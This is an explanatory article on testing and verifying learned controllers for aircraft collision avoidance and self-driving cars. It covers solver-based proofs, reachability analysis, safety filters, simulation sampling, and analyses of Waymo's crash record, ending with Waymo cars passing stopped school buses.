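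| Set unit 2's total to $-x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every equation now holds and every value is within its limits, so $x=0.5$ is a solution, and the solver found it without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### What Reluplex found, and what tools can do now

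| Property | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both true for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
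| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | True for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |
| Three other checks of consistent advice in a region | True, with one network tested for each | 5.5 to 50 hours |

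This was a large advance in 2017, as the networks were about ten times the size of any that earlier methods had verified. General-purpose solvers failed on most of a set of simpler questions about the same networks, even with four hours per question.

The two false properties had different causes. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that has just been told to turn may be told to turn again even though the intruder is far away. The developers judged this acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than in the 35 networks. The counterexample to the "weak left" property, however, exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The solver's output looks the same in both situations, so somebody who understands the encounters has to decide whether the property or the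 network is wrong.

Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the advice. For one input, no change of up to 0.025 in any of the values altered the advice, but some change of at most 0.05 did. Such a proof shows that nearby inputs get the same advice, but not that the advice is good.

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that still includes the ACAS Xu networks, as 186 pairs of network and property. Tools now get 116 seconds for each pair, whereas some pairs originally took days. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although tools cannot necessarily settle every question about it. For six smaller image classifiers, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000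 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and left 5% of them unresolved.

Much of the improvement comes from better bounds. In the two-unit network, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0,-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1$$

which proves the property with no splitting at all. Tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate bounds of this sort through all the layers on a graphics processor, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

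The solvers can be wrong. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and its organisers know the answers to some of the problems in advance. Until the 2026 rules, its allowance for rounding meant that one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct.

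### Why one good decision is not enough

Suppose a car starts 30 to 32 metres behind a slower one that keeps a constant speed, and closes at 9 to 10 metres per second. The following car's controller coasts while the gap is 20 metres or more and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the car can manage, when the gap is smaller. Someone has proved that the controller always brakes when the gap is below 20 metres.

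| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 to 32 m | 9 to 10 m/s | Coast |
| 1 s | 20 to 23 m | 9 to 10 m/s | Coast |
| 2 s | 10 to 14 m | 9 to 10 m/s | Brake |
| 3 s | 2 to 7 m | 5 to 6 m/s | Brake |
| 4 s | −2 to 4 m | 1 to 2 m/s | Brake |

A negative gap means a collision. The controller followed its rule at every step, but at 2 seconds a car closing at 10 metres per second needed 12.5 metres to stop closing and might have had only 10.

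The table is a small closed-loop reachability analysis. "Closed-loop" means that it models the vehicle's motion as well as the controller, so each action affects the next situation. An analyst starts with a set of possible states, works out all the states the controller's actions could lead to, and repeats this with the new set. If no set contains an unsafe state, including in the moments between decisions, no run from those starting states can reach one within the period analysed. If a new set also lies entirely inside the previous one, the guarantee has no time limit.

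Exact sets of reachable states quickly become complicated, so tools enclose them in simple shapes such as boxes. The box at 1 second includes a gap of 20 metres with a closing speed of 9 metres per second, which could only have come from a starting gap of 29 metres. Including unreachable states like this one cannot make the analysis miss a danger, so a successful analysis still proves safety within the model. But it can cause a false alarm, so a failed analysis may only mean that the boxes were too large.

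A barrier certificate avoids following the sets step by step. It is a function of the state that starts below some level, never increases as the system moves, and is above that level in every unsafe state. For a car that is already braking, with gap $g$ and closing speed $v$, one such function is

$$B(g,v)=\frac{v^2}{8}-g$$

which is the distance the car needs minus the distance it has. Braking at 4 metres per second squared reduces both at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. A car that starts to brake at 20 metres while closing at 10 metres per second has $B=-7.5$, and it stops closing with 7.5 metres to spare. Finding such a function for a complicated system is much harder. As Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

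### Repairing a controller that fails

When the analysis fails, forbidding the last action before the collision may not prevent it. In the example above, the car was already braking as hard as it could by then. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ReachECO that works backwards from the failure until it finds a step where a different action would have helped. In the example, that step is at 1 second, and if the car brakes then instead of coasting, the gap never falls below 7.5 metres.

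ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the possible situations into cells and take one fixed action in each. It looks for new actions that avoid every danger found so far, because a change that prevents one collision may cause another. It then adds a patch that changes only the chosen cells, whereas retraining can change behaviour anywhere.

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on a cruise control task much like the example. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When it started with the boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable, repair and verification took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining similar controllers on their failures until they passed took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without that boundary, and with full braking as the only alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds.

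In Kresse and colleagues' steering task, the original controller had no unsafe moment in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed the analysis. Some of those cells lay in regions that the simulated runs almost never visited, so sampling could have missed a real danger there. Kresse and colleagues could not determine whether the danger was real and rare or a product of oversized boxes in the analysis.

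The proofs are only as reliable as the model of the surroundings. In the cruise control task, the car in front never changes speed, so the result does not cover a car that brakes suddenly. All the tasks involve few variables, because both the analysis and the search for repairs require much more computation as variables are added.

### Guarantees from sampling

Some recent work uses "verified" for a different kind of result. Samari and colleagues classify guarantees derived from data by what supports them. Some rely on a known limit to how sharply a system's behaviour can change between tested points, some rely on the system's mathematical structure, and statistical guarantees rely on random samples and allow for some failures.

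Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, train a policy on a set of simulated scenarios and then test it on new random ones. If it fails any, they add the failures to the training set and start again. If it passes them all, they issue a certificate that, with 99% confidence, the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. The reasoning is that a policy with a failure rate $p$ above 1% would pass $N$ independent tests with probability

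$$(1-p)^N<0.99^N$$

In a single test with the number of scenarios fixed beforehand, 459 passes in a row are enough to show with 99% confidence that the policy fails less than 1% of the time, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000. One reason to require more is that each round of retraining and testing gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

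The method needs no equations for the network or the simulator, so it works on problems far beyond current proofs, such as making a simulated humanoid run without falling. It is also demanding by the field's standards. Curcio and colleagues checked 25 policies from a widely used public library for safety alone, and only six passed.

However, they describe their policies as "formally verified" and write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The certificate supports only the weaker claim that the humanoid probably falls in no more than one scenario in 100, if scenarios keep arising as they did in the simulator. If each scenario were a 10 km drive and each failure a crash, that limit would allow one crash every 1,000 km, twice the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk teenage drivers. A proof rules out all failures within its model, but it doesn't show how often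 the real world departs from that model.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

The ACAS X developers commissioned proofs about the airliner version while they were still working on it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advisory is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision. They could not prove that the system prevents every near mid-air collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to work.

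For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, $a$ (about 8 feet per second squared), the aircraft reaches that rate after about 3 seconds. From then on, its height gain after $t$ seconds is

$$25t-\frac{25^2}{2a}\approx 25t-39\ \text{feet}$$

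The aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet. If an intruder is approaching head-on at the same height and the two are closing at 800 feet per second, they must be more than about 4,900 feet apart when the climb begins to keep the required 500 feet of horizontal distance until the aircraft has gained 100 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues derived such conditions for 16 vertical advisories and for "clear of conflict", allowing for a delay in which the pilot might accelerate the wrong way. They proved the conditions correct with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof does not depend on the ACAS X table, so it remains valid when developers change it.

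They then compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming a three-second delay, the advice at 97.7% of points was either provably safe or given where no advisory was provably safe. The published figure combines these two groups, so it does not show that 97.7% of the table is safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was not proven safe even though a provably safe alternative existed. The grid is finer where danger is greater, so these percentages of grid points do not translate into percentages of flights.

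In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still about 1,800 feet apart. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off about 155 feet higher, and the intruder descends to that height after about 21 seconds, just as the two meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to the table's poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

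Many of the other disagreements may be harmless, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, while ACAS X could strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who complies within the stated delay without turning. It therefore doesn't cover the roughly one in three crews who, according to FAA figures, do not follow a climb or descend advisory. The comparison also covered only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, and an advisory can have the best blended score without being the best at any of those points.

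### Filters that override the controller

Jeannin and colleagues proposed using the safe regions during flight. A separate program, or safety filter, would check each advisory against the regions before the pilot received it, and replace any unsafe advisory with a safe one if one existed. PlusAI's Guardrails layer for trucks works on a similar principle, although the company has published no proof for it.

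For the car with the 20-metre rule, a filter could let an action through only if, one second later, the car would still have room to brake:

$$g'>\frac{(v')^2}{8}$$

where $g'$ and $v'$ are the new gap and closing speed. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, coasting leaves 20 metres where the car needs 12.5, so the filter allows it. At 20 metres, coasting would leave only 10, so the filter brakes instead. Since braking keeps the car within the condition, the filter always has a safe action available, provided that the car starts within the condition and the one in front keeps its speed. The proof concerns only the filter and the brakes. It is just as valid if the learned controller is enormous, badly trained or impossible to analyse.

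But the filter guarantees only what its condition covers. Suppose a 4.5-metre-long car follows a slow queue over a railway crossing, and the queue stops with only 2 metres of free road beyond the tracks. The car ends up standing on the tracks, because at every step it had room to stop before hitting the vehicle in front, so the filter allowed it to continue. If the filter also requires the car to stay at least 1 metre from every object while moving, a cyclist who stops 80 centimetres away can keep it on the tracks after the queue has moved on.

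To prevent this, the designer has to specify where the car must not stop. The filter would then check that the car can stop in an acceptable place, as well as without hitting anything. It would allow the car onto the crossing only if there were at least 4.5 metres of free road beyond it, plus a margin. Otherwise, the car would wait before the tracks. Junctions and the exits of fire stations can go on the same list. A motorway lane is harder, because a car in the middle lane may have no acceptable stopping place within its braking distance. A strict filter would keep the car off the motorway, so the designer has to allow another fallback, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder, and prove that it is safe in traffic.

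## Estimating the accident rate from simulation and service

Engineers estimate the accident rate by sampling, first in simulation and later from vehicles in service. A proof that a filter never allows a dangerous action does not give this rate, because it also depends on how often traffic produces each situation. As the controller improves, there are fewer accidents to count in both simulation and service.

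### Making rare crashes common

Suppose a controller has a probability $p$ of one in a million of crashing in each encounter. Plain random testing simulates $N$ encounters and divides the number of crashes by $N$. The typical error of that estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Here $Np$ is the expected number of crashes. An error of 10% requires 100 expected crashes, and so 100 million encounters. At one second per encounter, a single computer would need more than three years.

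Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in }x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of encounter $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise. The evaluation of the AI Clinician used the same kind of weighting, but the doctors' past decisions determined its $Q$, whereas the tester chooses $Q$ here.

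For example, suppose the car crashes only if the driver ahead brakes hard just as a cyclist swerves alongside, and that these events are independent, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The tester makes each happen half the time. A quarter of the runs then end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million. The average over all runs is one in a million, which matches the true crash probability, and 300 runs are enough for a 10% error.

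Using fewer runs works only if the tester knows which events to make common. If the car also crashes one time in a million for a reason the tester never thought of, 300 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in 2015. Their simulator normally uses random numbers to decide what each pilot does in the next second. In a stress test, a search program chooses those numbers instead. It tries many continuations and runs more simulations of the promising ones.

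The program scores each path by adding the log probabilities of its steps, so more probable paths score higher. If the aircraft miss each other, the program subtracts a large penalty that grows with the distance between them. This penalty guides the search toward near mid-air collisions even before it has found one.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it examined and 25% of the three-aircraft ones. In one two-aircraft encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the first pilot took to respond, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In one three-aircraft encounter, each pair exchanged messages about which should climb, the messages conflicted, and all three aircraft were advised to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about that deadlock. Given the same computing time, the search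 found many more near mid-air collisions than random simulation did.

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the program found at least one path to a near mid-air collision, however improbable. Neither it nor the other percentages are accident rates. A path's score doesn't give a rate either. The path with the altitude crossing had a probability density of about $5\times10^{-18}$, but that describes one exact sequence of movements, and a rate would have to include all the similar sequences that end the same way. For a rate, Lee and colleagues cite risk ratios of 0.28% for ACAS X and 0.8% for TCAS, from 1.5 million randomly generated encounters in which both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

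The failures also depend on the simulated pilots, who did not react to traffic advisories. Some suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that a real crew would probably have been watching for.

### A crash rate for an open-source driver

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimated a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with roundabouts, traffic lights and an unprotected left turn. The simulator uses importance sampling to make dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more frequent, as described in *Part I* of the study.

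The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles. Importance sampling has little benefit at the estimated rate, because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. It would be much more useful for a controller as safe as a human driver, which would take about 33 million simulated miles to produce 100 crashes.

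The laps also exposed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. It did not slow for drivers who were about to take its right of way until they were already in front of it. At one junction it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going.

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so their estimate covers only its decisions and leaves out every crash that would begin with a missed detection. A complete car could have a higher accident rate.

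### When the simulated people are wrong

More simulation runs reduce random error but don't correct for simulated road users that behave unrealistically. In an ACAS X experiment, the table optimised for a fixed pilot delay had more than twice as many near mid-air collisions when pilots' delays varied as when they were fixed. If real pilots' delays varied like that, a tester who simulated only fixed delays would have underestimated the rate of near mid-air collisions by more than half, even after a billion encounters.

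A biased simulator can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose that, per million miles, a cautious controller hits 1 vehicle in front and is hit from behind 6 times, while a bolder one hits 3 and is hit from behind twice. The bolder one has fewer collisions, 5 against 7. If simulated drivers react so quickly that only a third of the collisions from behind occur, the bolder controller has 3.7 collisions in simulation and the cautious one has 3.

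*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how existing simulations of dangerous situations represent what people do (behavioural), how vehicles move (kinematic) and how often each situation arises (distributional).

Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers and comparing the results with crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types resembled Ann Arbor's. This agreement is useful evidence, but it is weaker if the modellers used similar records to decide how often simulated drivers make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

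The check also provides little evidence about how people behave around a robot. Human drivers rarely stop on a green light for a car they expect to run a red one, so ordinary crash records contain few examples of how the drivers behind them respond. A stronger test would be to simulate a controller already on the road, predict its crashes and compare the prediction with its later crash record.

### Miles without an accident

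Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without an accident. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The upper limit for $\lambda$ at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to tests, though only roughly when there are few. At Mcity, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten of Liu and colleagues' track tests with a dummy car and a dummy child. Even if those ten were a random sample of such situations, a system that failed a quarter of the time would pass all ten about one time in 18.

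Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule to driving in 2016. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need

$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years.

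Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. It has a 22% chance of passing, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance. A fleet that does have deaths can still be shown to be safe enough, but only with more miles. Measuring the human rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

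Less severe events happen more often, so a fleet can gather evidence about them sooner. The table applies the rule of three to the national death rate above and to the human crash rates in Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which cover the five urban areas where the company reports results.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
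| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A good injury record does not guarantee a low death rate, because a controller may prevent most minor crashes and still have a rare fault at high speed. A fleet using such a controller, with five times the human death rate, would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, and its injury rate over those miles could be very low.

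### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result.

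Waymo publishes its percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together determine the counts below. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts and ignore uncertainty in the human crash rates.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
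| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain reductions this large. The figure for serious injuries is the least precise, because three more such crashes would have lowered it from 95% to 90%. If Waymo can't get the police report on a possible serious injury in time, it records the severity as unknown.

Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. They took data on the company's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties, excluding motorways. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

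A fleet's crash rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the  comparable human rate is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure makes an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, although Waymo cars rarely seem to be the ones that hit the vehicle in front.

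### Unreported crashes

Police records miss many human crashes, so Waymo assumes in its injury comparison that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The result therefore does not depend on the 32% figure, which is a national estimate and may not fit the particular cities being compared. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no correction.

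In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human at the wheel, which left 736. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund.

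Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 accidents over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had a rate of 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

Hughes (2026), in the sceptical article *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, pointed out that crash data are much harder to sort for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The sorting matters because counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents would put its rate well above the human rate. But for the two rates to be equal, Teoh and colleagues would have to have wrongly excluded 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents they left out. Only 16% of the incidents they judged unreportable, across all companies, had any mention of police involvement.

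Counts for individual crash types can still be too small to give a precise rate. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's later, larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

### Different roads

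Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore apply only to such roads, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Within each area, Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because its human mileage figures are annual averages.

Adjusting for location can greatly change how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo expects human drivers in San Francisco to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the average for the whole urbanised area, found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, since its figure would still be about 4.6 without it. Most of the rest is probably due to location, because Waymo's cars spend much of their time on dense city streets, where people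 crash more often. If 1.27 were the right comparison, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower.

Waymo comes out ahead of human drivers in either comparison. Its own approach is better in principle, because the benchmark should reflect how people would do on the streets where its cars drive. But people outside the company need to check a correction this large, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts by small area that they would need to do it.

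### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has somebody in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi may be empty. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone inside.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated how much empty driverless cars affect comparisons of crash severity. Someone was injured in 28% of 167 driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. This estimate is rough because passenger trips may also differ from empty ones in route and speed.

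Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy even when nobody is inside. Empty seats therefore cannot explain the 82% reduction in airbag crashes. This is good evidence of a benefit, although empty cars may still inflate the reduction in injuries.

Towing is a worse measure of severity because companies tow any automated car that can't resume driving by itself, even after slight damage to a sensor. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

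### Insurance claims and other companies

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general and 86% lower than for people driving recent models. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. The comparison with recent models partly answers CleanTechnica's complaint about the age of the cars, though the study is not independent of Waymo.

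Nobody can calculate similar rates for most other companies, because American law does not require them to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% of Waymo's crashes. Without the mileage, we cannot tell which company crashed more often per mile.

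Jang avoided the problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. But Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, and for all but one if cars with a remote operator don't count as driverless. Most evidence about robotaxis in general is therefore about Waymo's cars.

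Both studies rely on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. Those records showed the automated car hitting something in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on the descriptions when they judged who contributed most, although human readers may be less easily swayed by the wording.

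### After a software update

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software, so the average crash rate may differ from that of the version a passenger rides with. Suppose a company has driven 200 million miles without a serious injury and then installs a new version, which drives 5 million miles without one. Applied to the new version's miles alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6 serious-injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate in Waymo's cities.

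To count miles driven before an update as well, a developer needs a reason to think that the update did not add danger. This is easier after a small patch, such as those of Kresse and colleagues, than after retraining, because the patch leaves most of the controller's behaviour unchanged. If the developer can show that the new version acts exactly as the old one did in some set of situations, the old evidence about those situations still applies, provided that the new version does not meet the dangerous ones more often. For all other situations, the developer has to start again with simulation, track tests and new miles.

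Pooling data across software versions can also hide an update that raises the crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and an update then doubles the rate for the next 10 million miles. The overall rate rises only to about 0.70. But the new version alone has about 13 injury crashes, where the old one would have had about 7. If the update had not changed the rate, chance would produce at least 13 crashes about one time in 50.

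Dividing the record too finely leaves too few crashes in each part to estimate a rate reliably. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's rate fell from 3.05 reportable crashes per million miles in 2021 to zero in 2022, because it had one crash the first year and none the second. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every eight weeks covers 32 million miles with each version. That is enough to assess injuries, and serious injuries if they are rare, but a version would need to stay in use for well over a year to support any claim about deaths.

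Waymo gives this loss of statistical power as its reason for pooling data across versions. It tests every new version against acceptance criteria before release, and uses the crash record as a check on that process. This argument is partly convincing, because a process that kept releasing dangerous versions would probably have produced a worse record by now. But it treats each release as one observation, and there have been far fewer releases than miles. After 20 releases without a bad one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next will be bad is about 14%, even if all the releases are comparable.

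### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses happen often enough to reveal a change within days, but developers can use them in place of crashes only if the proportion that end in a crash stays about the same. Suppose one version of a driving controller brakes hard 100 times per 100,000 miles, and one in 10,000 of those events ends in a crash. If an update halves the hard braking but one event in 4,000 now ends in a crash, the crash rate rises by 25%.

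An update could easily reduce hard braking while making accidents more likely, because hard braking is something the controller does. For example, if an update makes a car slower to react to doubtful objects, the car will brake hard less often on most days but will occasionally hit one of the objects. Measures of the situation, such as time to collision and the deceleration a car would need to avoid a collision, are harder to improve without making the car safer.

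*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses such measures to work out what share of possible situations is dangerous for a controller, which avoids estimating how often each situation occurs. But the crash rate weights each dangerous situation by its probability, as the paper's equations show. A controller that is in danger in fewer kinds of situations can therefore crash more often if those situations are common.

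A developer can test a near-miss measure by checking whether earlier versions of its controller with more near misses also had more crashes of the same type. Close passes at crossings might predict collisions with pedestrians, but there is no reason to expect them to predict being hit from behind. The developer needs to recheck the relationship after a major software change. A link found in human drivers may not hold for a controller that reacts faster than they do.

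Near misses can show where to look for problems, even without a proven link to the crash rate. In Liu and colleagues' test with a pedestrian on a crossing, Autoware completed all 150 runs without a collision. It usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone, but in six runs it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it.

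## Finding unwanted behaviour that the accident rate does not show

Near-miss measures record how close a car comes to a collision, so they may not detect a car that breaks a law or blocks a street when nobody is nearby. In autumn 2025, Waymo's injury crash rate was well below that of human drivers, yet its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may step into the road from behind it.

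### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. It knew of only one incident and no crash, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it thought there had very likely been others.

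Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one of these, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district,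 Waymo refused to suspend service.

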